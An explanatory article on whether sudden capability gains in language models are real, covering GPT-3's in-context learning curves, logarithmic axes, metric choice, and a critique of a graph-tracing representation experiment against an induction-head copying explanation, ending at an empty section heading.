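# Flat-then-steep learning curves in language models, and whether sudden capability gains are real

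## Learning curves and what counts as a sudden gain

A learning curve plots how well a system performs a task against how much experience, training or capacity it has. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, some of these curves stay almost flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply. Some researchers take this shape as a sign that the model has formed a new internal structure, such as a map of the task. Others argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

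### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. A token in OpenAI's GPT-3 averages about 0.7 words (Brown, Mann et al., *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

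Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of stored numbers, to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Researchers usually measure progress with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1, and 4.61 for 0.01, so lower is better. Log loss is a continuous metric because it changes whenever that probability changes, even while the model's top choice is still wrong. Exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, is a threshold metric.

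Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model holds a list of numbers called activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activations after a layer as the sum of the activations before it, the output of an attention module, and the output of a small feed-forward network. The attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions over the text so far and uses them to blend the information stored there. This is how one token influences another. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, and 12,288 activations at every position.

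A model's weights stay fixed after training ends, but it computes new activations for each text. A model's representation of a word or task is the pattern of activations that encodes it.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In the standard setup, described in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), a task is a rule that assigns an output to each input. The prompt lists *n* inputs with their correct outputs, followed by one more input, and the model's prediction is the next token with the highest probability. An in-context learning curve plots performance against *n*, or against the number of tokens in the prompt.

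Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or merely recognises one it met in training. One experiment suggests that recognition accounts for much of the performance. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes how Min and colleagues replaced the correct outputs in the prompt with random ones, across 12 models and 26 datasets. Performance barely fell and stayed well above performance with no examples, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the format, the kind of input and the range of possible answers. The same post describes a contrary case, in which GPT-3 performed almost perfectly on an artificial task that paired sports with animals and vegetables with sports. The pairings in the prompt mattered there because ordinary text could not have supplied them. A curve for an unfamiliar task is therefore better evidence of learning from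 the prompt than a curve for a familiar one.

### Three horizontal axes

Researchers have reported jumps along three axes. The first is the number of examples or tokens in the prompt. The model stays the same as the prompt gets longer, so only its activations can change. The second is training steps, where each point on the curve is a snapshot of one model during training, and the weights differ from point to point. The third is model size, or the amount of computation spent on training, where each point is a separate model trained from scratch. Size and computation often increase together. For example, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each, so the larger models also took more computation.

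Evidence about how accuracy changes with model size does not carry over to other axes, such as the number of examples in the prompt. When GPT-3 models were given fifty examples of adding two two-digit numbers, accuracy was 11.9% for the model with 6.7 billion weights, 55.5% for the one with 13 billion and 100% for the one with 175 billion. The 13-billion model's accuracy was 15.4% with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. The drop between one example and fifty could not have been predicted from the results across model sizes, and neither set of results shows when the ability to add appeared during training.

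### The in-context curves of GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, uses the phrase "in-context learning curves" and illustrates them mainly with a toy task. The prompt shows a word with a stray punctuation mark or space after each letter, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model must recover "succession". The paper's full results give accuracy with no examples, one example and a hundred examples. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

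| Weights in the model | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples | Gain from the first example | Average gain from each later one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.00% | 1.18% | 4.18% | 1.2 points | 0.03 points |
| 6.7 billion | 0.42% | 3.46% | 11.0% | 3.0 points | 0.08 points |
| 13 billion | 0.89% | 6.62% | 27.3% | 5.7 points | 0.21 points |
| 175 billion | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 37.1 points | 0.22 points |

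Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models make better use of the information in a prompt, and the table supports this. Nearly all of the 175-billion-weight model's advantage over the 13-billion-weight model comes from the first example, and the average gain from each later example is almost the same for both. The largest model had less room left to improve, though, so its later examples may be more useful than their average gain of 0.22 points suggests. At every size, the first example helps far more than the average later one, so the curves are not flat and then steep.

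The same pattern appears on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. The largest model averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one per task and 73.2 with 32. Brown and colleagues described this as steady improvement with the number of examples. In a May 2020 post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist saw in the same plot a nearly flat line after the first example, with little sign of progressive learning. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 together added 4.3. nostalgebraist also complained that the paper had only two plots against the number of examples but many against model size, and asked what a model could learn from a fiftieth worked sum that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. That is a fair objection to using arithmetic to test learning from the prompt, and the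 13-billion-weight model's decline from 73.0% to 55.5% does not answer it.

One result in the paper does show a delay. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and Brown and colleagues recast it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise when they gave the model examples. The largest model scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with fifteen. They suggested that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. This is reasonable, but the version without examples used a different format, so the initial dip combines the effects of the example and the new format. The smallest model fell from 42.7% with no examples to 22.0% with one, and was still at 22.0% with fifteen.

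Later measurements on small open models are just as uneven. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with zero, one, five and ten examples. On one multiple-choice task, Mistral-7B rose from 0.80 to 0.91, although the examples showed only the answer format. Two other models scored 0.48 at every setting, exactly the score from always choosing option A. A flat curve like this need not lead to a later rise. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites findings that extra examples do not help consistently, especially in smaller models, where they can lengthen the prompt and dilute the useful examples.

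### What a logarithmic axis does

Researchers often draw these curves on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 example to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 32 to 64. This alone can make a curve look flat and then steep, even if each example adds exactly one point to the score.

| Examples | Score | Gain per added example | Rise since the previous mark on a logarithmic axis |
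|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 32 |

On a linear axis this is a straight line. On the logarithmic axis the marks are evenly spaced, and the line rises 7 points over the first three steps and 32 over the last. If the score is *bn* and the axis shows *x* = log₂ *n*, the curve is *b* · 2ˣ, an exponential. Conversely, a score that gains a fixed amount with every doubling looks straight on a logarithmic axis but steep and then flat on a linear one.

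A logarithmic axis also has no natural place for the result with no examples, because zero has no logarithm. A plot that starts at one example would leave out the biggest single gain in the data, the 37 points that GPT-3 gained from the first example on the stray-punctuation task.

The effect is just as strong for model size. On three-digit addition with fifty examples, GPT-3's three largest versions, with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion weights, scored 0.90%, 8.40% and 80.4%. The gain per doubling of size rose from about 8 points between the first two models to about 19 between the last two, so the curve steepens when size is plotted on a log scale. The same scores give a flattening curve on a linear scale, because the gain per billion weights fell from about 1.2 points to about 0.4.

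Neither a linear nor a logarithmic axis is correct in general. A logarithmic axis is reasonable for model size, because developers have tended to scale up by multiples and because log loss follows a simple power law in training computation. For the number of examples in a prompt, a linear axis seems the more natural default. If each example carries about as much information as the last, an acceleration per example needs an explanation, but an acceleration per doubling may not.

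### Discontinuities, kinks and steep smooth rises

"Sudden" can describe three different shapes. In a true discontinuity, the score jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. In a kink, the score is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. In a steep smooth rise, such as an S-shaped curve, the score can climb from 5% to 95% over a short stretch, but both the score and its slope change continuously.

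Changing to a logarithmic axis can turn a straight line into a bend, as the table shows, but it cannot create a discontinuity or a kink where there was none, nor remove one. That makes these two shapes sturdier claims than "flat, then steep". They are also much harder to establish. GPT-3's family had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, a gap of more than thirteenfold, and a leap, a kink or a smooth climb could all pass through the points on either side of it. More closely spaced measurements help. As the points draw together, the difference between neighbours shrinks towards nothing on a smooth curve, whereas at a discontinuity it keeps its size. (The number of examples is a whole number, so on that axis there is a limit to how close the points can get.)

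The term "breakpoint", meaning the point where a slow rise becomes a fast one, needs the same caution. Fitting two straight lines to a curve will produce a breakpoint even when the curve is perfectly smooth. Averaging, by contrast, can hide abrupt changes. If a model switches abruptly from wrong to right on each of a hundred prompts, but at a different length for each, its average score rises gradually.

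### Three meanings of "real"

People who argue over whether a jump is real are often defending different claims. One claim is that the jump would still appear under a different metric. The scoring critique is the objection that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual progress look abrupt. For example, in the GPT-3 family of models, log loss on ordinary text improved smoothly with training computation, while scores on arithmetic, where Brown and colleagues required the exact answer, rose sharply at the largest sizes. This contrast can't by itself show that the metric produced the jump, because the loss was measured on text of every kind and the accuracy only on arithmetic. A fair test would apply both measures to the same arithmetic problems.

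The choice of metric can also change the shape of a curve that plots performance against the number of examples. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models grade the reading difficulty of texts from four collections. The correlation between the models' ordering and the true ordering rose from 0.603 with no examples to 0.646 with one per difficulty level, then fell to 0.640 and 0.634 as more were added. Accuracy at choosing the exact level kept rising throughout, so only the correlation suggests that learning stopped after one example per level.

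The claim that the jump was unforeseeable is separate from the claim that it was abrupt, and it depends on what data the forecaster had. Someone with results from only GPT-3's six smallest versions, which all scored below 1% on three-digit addition, would have had little reason to expect 80%. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and even a smooth curve can surprise a forecaster if all the available measurements come from its flat part.

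The third claim is that something inside the model changed abruptly. A score alone cannot establish this. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural evidence, which comes from comparing a model's inputs with its outputs, from mechanistic evidence, which comes from examining the activations and weights that produce those outputs. An internal component might form quickly while accuracy rises slowly, because the rest of the model is slow to make use of it. Accuracy might also jump when a slowly growing internal signal outweighs a competing one. To test the claim, researchers have to track the model's internals and its performance along the same axis, as they did in the graph-tracing experiment, where a model predicts the next step of a random walk through a hidden network of words.

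## Learning a hidden graph from a random walk

The graph-tracing experiment comes from *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations". It tested whether a language model can set aside a word's meaning from training and use the word in a role that only the prompt defines, as a reader does on hearing that "strawberry" is the name of a new product. The researchers recorded both accuracy and activations as the prompt grew. The result is the clearest experimental support for the idea that a model builds a representation from early examples and uses it on later ones.

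### The task and its score

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points, or nodes, with links between some of them. Park and colleagues placed common words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a graph, so that a word's neighbours had nothing to do with its meaning. They used a square grid with links between horizontal and vertical neighbours, a ring, and a honeycomb of hexagons. For the grid, a program started at one word, moved to a random neighbour, wrote down the word there, and repeated this many times. One such walk begins "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera". The prompt contains only this list of words, up to 1,400 in the main demonstration, and no description of the grid. For the ring, they drew random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk, so the end of one pair gives no clue to the start of the next.

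The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The researchers repeated the tests on a version of it tuned to follow instructions, on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Earlier neuroscience work used a similar design. People watched sequences of pictures generated by walks on a hidden graph, and brain scans showed a structured map forming in the hippocampal–entorhinal region.

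The score, "rule-following accuracy", is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. In the chain apple–car–bird–water, if the current word is "car", a model that gives "apple" 0.3 and "bird" 0.2 scores 0.5. The metric is continuous, so the scoring critique doesn't apply to it.

However, the score can rise without the model learning the grid's structure. A word on a 4×4 grid has three neighbours on average, so guessing evenly among the sixteen words earns 3/16, or 18.8%. The blogger jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, used this figure as the chance level in a replication where Llama-3.1-8B reached about 89%. At the start of a prompt, the model can score well below chance because it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, and it can gain nearly 19 points just by learning which sixteen words the prompt uses. Links also run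 both ways, so on a walk the word before the current one is always a valid next word. A model that always predicted that word would score 100% while knowing nothing else about the grid.

### Dirichlet energy

To track the representations, Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens, separately at each layer. They then computed the Dirichlet energy of these averages:

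E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word *i*, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of squared distances between the vectors of linked words, with each link counted twice, once in each direction.

The chain of four words makes a small example. Suppose each representation is a single number instead of a vector of thousands.

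| Arrangement | apple | car | bird | water | Squared distances along the three links | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of order | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9, 4, 1 | 28 |
| In order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| In order, half the scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| All at one point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Putting the words in order cuts the energy from 28 to 6. Shrinking the whole arrangement also cuts it, and putting every word on one spot brings it to zero but destroys all information about the chain. A fall in energy can therefore mean either that neighbours have moved closer together or that all the words have.

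Park and colleagues knew this. They pointed out that the energy never reached zero, and that a model with identical representations for every word could hardly have predicted neighbours well. They also recomputed the energy after standardising the representations (subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread) and found similar but noisier curves, though the fall looks much smaller in proportion. On the 4×4 grid, the plotted values for Llama-3.1-8B span roughly 0.01 to 0.05 on the main measure, a drop of up to four-fifths, and 0.09 to 0.13 after standardising, a drop of less than a third. On the ten-word ring, the standardised values span only about 0.205 to 0.235. A good part of the original fall was probably due to a general contraction of the representations.

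### Pictures of the representations

Each activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Using the first two directions as axes gives a two-dimensional plot of the vectors.

Park and colleagues drew such maps for the 4×4 grid from activations after layer 26 (of 32), at 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens of context. As the context grew, the sixteen words formed a grid, with neighbours next to each other. The ten words from the ring graph formed a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" lay close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they had moved to opposite sides of the ring, matching their positions in the hidden graph.

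The grid in the pictures is wide in the middle and cramped at the edges. Park and colleagues attributed this distortion to the random walk visiting central words more often than corner words.

Maps of this kind can mislead, because two directions out of thousands may show a pattern that plays little part in the whole. Park and colleagues defended theirs with a theorem. If a set of representations minimises the Dirichlet energy, and constraints on its spread keep it from collapsing, then its leading principal components must equal the graph's "spectral embedding", a standard way of drawing a graph so that linked nodes lie close together. They measured how closely the model's components matched that drawing, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The match was 0.95 for both components on the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, and about 0.75 on the honeycomb. "The model minimises energy" therefore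 describes the honeycomb result less well than the other two.

A later paper, *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), offers a theory of why the energy is low. It analyses a simplified transformer in which attention at each word draws only on particular other words, such as those that can follow it in the walk. Each layer replaces a word's vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. Repeating this through many layers smooths away differences between neighbours and leaves the broad layout of the graph. The theory assumes this attention pattern instead of deriving it, but Yang and colleagues found that the pattern accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

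### Days of the week

Unlike words such as "sand" and "opera", the days of the week have a natural order that a new graph can conflict with, and earlier work had shown that models represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days, placed them on a ring in the new order, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from that ring.

The calendar circle still filled the first two principal components, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. When they computed the energy separately for each pair of components, it fell in the third and fourth. So the model had added a second arrangement while keeping the old one, which still accounted for more of the variation.

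The model's predictions changed more completely than its representations. At first it followed the ordinary order of the week. The probability on those answers dropped quickly, then faded slowly over hundreds of examples, while the probability on the shuffled order rose until it dominated. Accuracy on the new task was eventually good even though the ordinary order still dominated the map of the representations. This is a reason not to read the maps too literally, because the most visible structure in a representation need not be the one that governs the output. The persistence of the old order also fits poorly with the paper's summary, which describes a sudden reorganisation "from" the old representations "to" the new ones.

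### The slow phase and the fast phase

Accuracy in the graph-tracing task improved very slowly at first, then began to climb steeply after a certain amount of context. Park and colleagues located the change by fitting two straight lines to the curve, and they call the point where the lines meet the transition point. It came at 25.58 examples for a grid of 16 words and 12.86 for a ring of 10.

They repeated this for grids of up to 361 words and rings of up to 1,000, and the two phases appeared throughout. On larger grids the breakpoint *t* moved to the right, following a power law *t* = *c* · *n*ᵏ, where *n* is the number of words. Each doubling of *n* therefore multiplies the breakpoint by 2ᵏ. The paper describes the law in terms of both the side of the grid, *m*, and the number of nodes, *n*. The two descriptions are compatible because *n* = *m*², which makes the exponent for *m* twice the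 exponent for *n*.

The central result is that on all three graphs, in the layers they plotted, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. They report the same order in all five models. From this they concluded that the model learns the structure correctly before it can make valid predictions.

The horizontal axis in these plots is logarithmic, so the fit describes gains per doubling of the context. Suppose, with invented slopes, that accuracy rises 2 points per doubling before a breakpoint at 25.6 examples and 30 points per doubling after it. Each extra example then adds about 0.11 points just before the breakpoint and about 1.7 just after it. By the hundredth example the gain is down to 0.43 points, although the slope on the logarithmic plot hasn't changed. On a linear axis the bend would still be visible, but the curve would be steepest right after it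 and then gradually flatten.

It is less certain that the data contain a true bend, because a two-line fit always has one. Park and colleagues compared their fit with two formulas for memorisation, but comparing it with a smooth S-shaped curve would be a stricter test.

They liken the breakpoint to a second-order phase transition. In a first-order transition, the quantity itself jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition, only its slope changes abruptly, as with the magnetisation of iron when it cools through its critical temperature. The comparison therefore implies that accuracy changes slope at the breakpoint but does not jump. Yet in the captions of the paper's appendix, they describe "an abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance for the same kind of curve. The fit supports only a change of slope, because its two lines meet.

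The energy supports the word "sudden" even less than accuracy does. A fit can locate a bend in the accuracy curve, but the caption to the energy plots describes the model as "continuously" developing its representation of the task. The maps in which the 4×4 grid takes shape are from 200 to 1,400 tokens, long after accuracy on a grid of that size has passed its breakpoint at about 26 tokens.

### The memorisation baseline

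A model could do well at this task without any map. It could wait until the current word had appeared before, look up what came next to it then, and repeat that. Park and colleagues call this the memorisation solution. Assume that each token is a random draw from *n* words and that one earlier appearance is enough for a perfect answer. The chance that a given word is missing from a single draw is (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the chance that it is missing from all *l* draws is that fraction to the power *l*. The expected accuracy after *l* tokens is therefore

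1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ

They also considered a more cautious memoriser that needs two earlier appearances. For this they subtracted the probability of exactly one appearance, *l* · (1/*n*) · ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ⁻¹. With 25 words, the formulas give these values:

| Tokens of context | One appearance needed | Two appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 5.8% |
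| 25 | 64.0% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Park and colleagues compared both curves with the model's accuracy on a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring. The model's curve had a long, nearly flat stretch and then a bend, a shape that neither formula produces. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, the model generally scored below both memorisers. The researchers took this as a sign that a different process was involved.

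That rules out only a perfect memoriser. A model that copies earlier pairs imperfectly, or uses them only after seeing them several times, would also fall below both curves. In the table, the memoriser that needs a single appearance gains most from its first tokens and less from each later one. The memoriser that needs two appearances gains about 0.6 points per token over the first ten tokens and about 1.4 per token over the next fifteen, so it starts slowly even on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, both curves look flat and then steep. A flat start followed by a steep rise is therefore not in itself evidence against memorisation, and the case against it depends on the exact shape of the curve.

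The formula also fits the ring better than the grid, because random pairs on a ring visit every word equally often, as the formula assumes. A walk on a grid often returns immediately to the word it just left, so a real memoriser there would do better than the formula at first and worse later. Correcting for this would widen the gap between the formula and the model's slow phase, which supports Park and colleagues' case against an ideal memoriser.

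The shift of the breakpoint with graph size can't settle the question either. For large *n*, the first formula is close to 1 − e^(−*l*/*n*), where *l* is the number of tokens and *n* the number of words, so doubling the number of words doubles the context needed for any given score. A memoriser's curve therefore also shifts to the right as a power law in graph size, with exponent 1, and only the value of the exponent could distinguish the two accounts.

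### Percolation

To explain the breakpoint, Park and colleagues used percolation, a model from statistical physics. The model starts with nodes and no links, then adds links at random, one at a time. At first the links form small, separate clusters. Near a critical number of links, these merge into one large connected component, in which every node can reach every other, that spans much of the graph. On an infinite square grid, this happens when half of the possible links are in place. The size of the largest cluster changes continuously at that point but its slope does not, so the process counts as a second-order transition.

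Dirichlet energy connects this picture to the representations. Removing the link between "car" and "bird" splits the chain apple–car–bird–water into two pieces. Placing "apple" and "car" at 0 and "bird" and "water" at 3 then gives an energy of zero. This arrangement shows which words are in the same piece but not their order within it. Minimising the energy therefore yields uninformative maps while a graph is in fragments. Once the fragments join, the lowest-energy arrangement that keeps the words apart has to reflect the graph's layout. If a model gradually registers links from the prompt, its representations could become informative at about the time those links form a large component.

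Park and colleagues called this analogy to percolation "still loose". Their graphs are small, and in small systems percolation produces a gradual S-shaped rise that sharpens only as the system grows. They judged that testing a percolation theory of the breakpoint would take graphs differing in size by a factor of at least 100, but their grids, from 16 to 361 words, differ by a factor of only about 23.

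The way the prompts were built raises another problem for the percolation analogy. Each step of a random walk starts where the last one ended, so the links in a grid prompt form a single connected piece from the first step onward, with no separate clusters to join. The analogy can hold only for the links the model has picked up, and supporting it would require evidence that the model misses many links at first and then picks them up in scattered places.

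The ring prompts contain scattered links, but a ring is the least favourable shape for percolation. Two missing links split it, so on a very large ring a dominant component appears only when almost every link is present. If each example is one pair, 13 examples on a ten-word ring reveal on average 10 × (1 − 0.9¹³), or about 7.5, of its ten links. That would typically leave two or three pieces at the fitted breakpoint. With only ten words, it is hard to say whether such a graph counts as connected or fragmented.

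### The argument from representations

Put as premises, the case runs as follows:

1. As the context grows, the model's representations take on the structure of the graph before accuracy rises.
2. The model uses that structure to predict the next word.
3. So early examples go into building the structure and bring little visible gain, and later examples bring a large one.

The evidence for the first premise is the timing of the energy minimum, which is consistent across models, but the way the energy was measured weakens this evidence. Averages over few occurrences of a word are noisy, and the noise increases the distance between them. If single occurrences scatter around a word's true position with variance *s*², noise adds 2*s*²/*k* to the expected squared distance between two averages over *k* occurrences each. Park and colleagues ran one prompt starting from each word, so the number of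 occurrences per word grew roughly in step with the number of tokens until the 50-token window was full. The energy would fall over that stretch even if the model's representations never changed, and the breakpoint for the 16-word grid lies inside it. Standardising should remove some of this effect. Comparing linked with unlinked words would remove more, because noise increases both distances equally.

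The theory of Yang and colleagues doesn't predict when the transition happens. It shows that a word's activations at position *k* lie within γ/√*k* of a fixed vector, where γ is a constant. This bound halves whenever the context quadruples, so it doesn't imply a sudden change at any particular length. The theory also assumes a prompt more than ten times as long as the list of words. For a 16-word grid, that means over 160 tokens, which is well into the fast phase.

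On the second premise, the conference summary by Park and colleagues claims that non-trivial performance "requires" the model to infer a connected component. Their own baseline shows that the task doesn't require this, since a memoriser with 25 words reaches 87% after 50 tokens without representing the graph as a whole. The premise therefore needs evidence about what this particular model does.

In one direct test, Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in a prompt and changed its first two principal components to match those of another word, which in effect moved it to another place on the map. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new location. They did this for 1,000 prompts and every possible target.

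| Change to the activation | Ring: top prediction is a neighbour of the target | Grid: top prediction is a neighbour of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components moved | 61% | 57% |
| First three components moved | 77% | 68% |

Moving a word on the map redirects the model's predictions far more often than a random change does. Park and colleagues called the method rudimentary and concluded that the components have some causal effect on the output but don't fully explain it. The test also doesn't show whether the map must form before accuracy rises, since a map can influence predictions once it exists even if accuracy rose before it formed. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* instead attributes the accuracy to heads that copy earlier word pairs. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations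 Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can use such maps.

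## Whether the new representations cause the improvement

The argument from representations holds only if the model uses its map of the graph to predict the next word. Arditi challenged this premise in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Arditi repeated Park and colleagues' 4×4 grid experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same accuracy and the same kind of map, but argued that the accuracy comes from copying and that the map is a by-product.

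### Copying earlier pairs

On a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" before is one of its neighbours, so predicting that word the next time "apple" appears is always a valid step. A model that has seen "apple bird" and "apple house" can split its probability between "bird" and "house" and score 100% without representing where any of these words are on the grid.

An induction circuit does this copying with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the activations at each position, so the activations at "bird" also record that "apple" came before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to positions with that record, here the position of "bird", and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

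To find these heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32. In the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and a previous-token head should attend to the token just before the current one. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both behaviours, then set the outputs of the top ones to zero while the model traced the grid.

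| Heads switched off | Accuracy with a long prompt | Grid in the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing the top 32 induction heads left the map intact but cut accuracy by more than half. The map alone is therefore not enough for good performance, which counts against the idea that accuracy rises sharply because the map has formed. The map may still contribute to accuracy. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the map but also cut off information that the induction heads need, so either loss could explain the drop to 0.30. To settle the question, an experiment would have to destroy the map while leaving copying intact, which none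 of these ablations does.

Accuracy also kept rising with context after the induction heads were removed, but it levelled off without the previous-token heads. Weaker copying heads outside the top 32 or some use of the map could explain the remaining rise.

Heads that pass a copying test may also do other things. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, switched off the highest-ranked induction heads in 36-layer models. The models then did worse on few-shot benchmarks and at predicting tokens late in a text. The loss of accuracy on the grid shows that these heads matter, but not that literal copying of word pairs is all they contribute.

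### How mixing neighbours draws a map

If copying produces the accuracy, the map still needs an explanation. Arditi's is that previous-token heads create it as a side effect. They add information about the preceding word, which on a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's activations then contain the word itself plus an average of its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over all neighbours *j* of *i*

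A ring of six words shows what this does. Give each word a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that the squared distance between any two is 2 and the vectors carry no trace of the ring. After mixing, the first two words become

ẽ₁ = e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₆ and ẽ₂ = e₂ + ½e₁ + ½e₃.

Their difference is ½e₁ − ½e₂ − ½e₃ + ½e₆, and its squared length is 4 × ¼ = 1. The other distances follow in the same way.

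| Position on the ring | Squared distance before mixing | Squared distance after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 2 | 1 |
| Two steps apart | 2 | 2.5 |
| Opposite | 2 | 3 |

After mixing, words that are closer on the ring have closer vectors. The squared distances along the six links add up to 12 before mixing and 6 after, so the Dirichlet energy halves. The squared distances over all fifteen pairs add up to 30 both before and after, so mixing doesn't shrink distances overall. On the first two principal components of the mixed vectors, which account for 90% of the variance, the six words lie at the corners of a regular hexagon.

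Arditi ran the same calculation for the 4×4 grid with sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing arranged them into a recognisable grid. The real activations also showed signs of mixing. When "math" came after "plane", its activations tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

The blogger jackransome found that different walks produced maps in similar directions of the activation space when the words kept their places on the grid, but that the directions were barely related when the same words moved to new places. The blogger had not expected this, but mixing predicts it, because a word's vector depends on its neighbours.

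Neighbour mixing can produce both the map and the low energy in a system that makes no predictions, which weakens the original argument. Neither is therefore evidence that the model inferred the graph in order to use it.

The formula is still a simplification, because a real attention head passes on a compressed version of the previous word's activations instead of adding the whole vector. Arditi also pointed out that it is still unexplained why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens when previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. The need to average over several occurrences of each word explains little of this delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over the most recent 50 tokens, or about three occurrences per word, whether the prompt had 200 tokens or 1,400.

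Arditi suggested that Yang and colleagues' theory might give a fuller account. In that theory, attention spreads over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, and the resulting average stabilises as the prompt grows, so one would expect the map to sharpen gradually.

But the theory doesn't fit Arditi's ablations neatly. A previous-token head attends to a single position, while Yang and colleagues describe their attention pattern as a generalisation of induction heads. Removing the strongest induction heads did not eliminate the map. The theory could still be consistent with the ablations if many weaker heads do the spreading, but the ablations did not test this. The theory also covers only how the map forms, so it would hold whether or not later layers used the map.

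### Copying that starts slowly

The memorisation formulas that Park and colleagues rejected describe an ideal copier, so a model that comes to rely on copying gradually remains possible.

Such a model might give copying little weight early in the prompt, when a list of unrelated words could continue in many ways and there is little sign that pairs will recur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *l* tokens the model gives copying a weight of *l*/(*l* + 100) and gives the rest to continuations learned in training, which are almost never valid. With sixteen words visited at random, the expected score is the weight on copying times the chance that the current word has appeared before.

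| Tokens | Chance that the word has appeared before | Weight on copying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.6% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 72.5% | 16.7% | 12.1% |
| 40 | 92.4% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 80 | 99.4% | 44.4% | 44.2% |
| 160 | nearly 100% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The first doubling adds 3 points and the fourth adds almost 18. By 1,000 tokens the score is 91%, close to the accuracy Arditi measured. The curve starts slowly, speeds up and stays below both memorisation formulas, even though the calculation includes no representation of the graph. Testing against the real data would show whether a curve of this kind fits as well as two straight lines do.

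Arditi's experiments also leave that question open. They show that copying heads matter once the prompt is long, but they don't show when the model begins to rely on them. A direct test of gradual copying would track the heads' influence on the output token by token and compare it with the breakpoint in accuracy.

### Deleting the map

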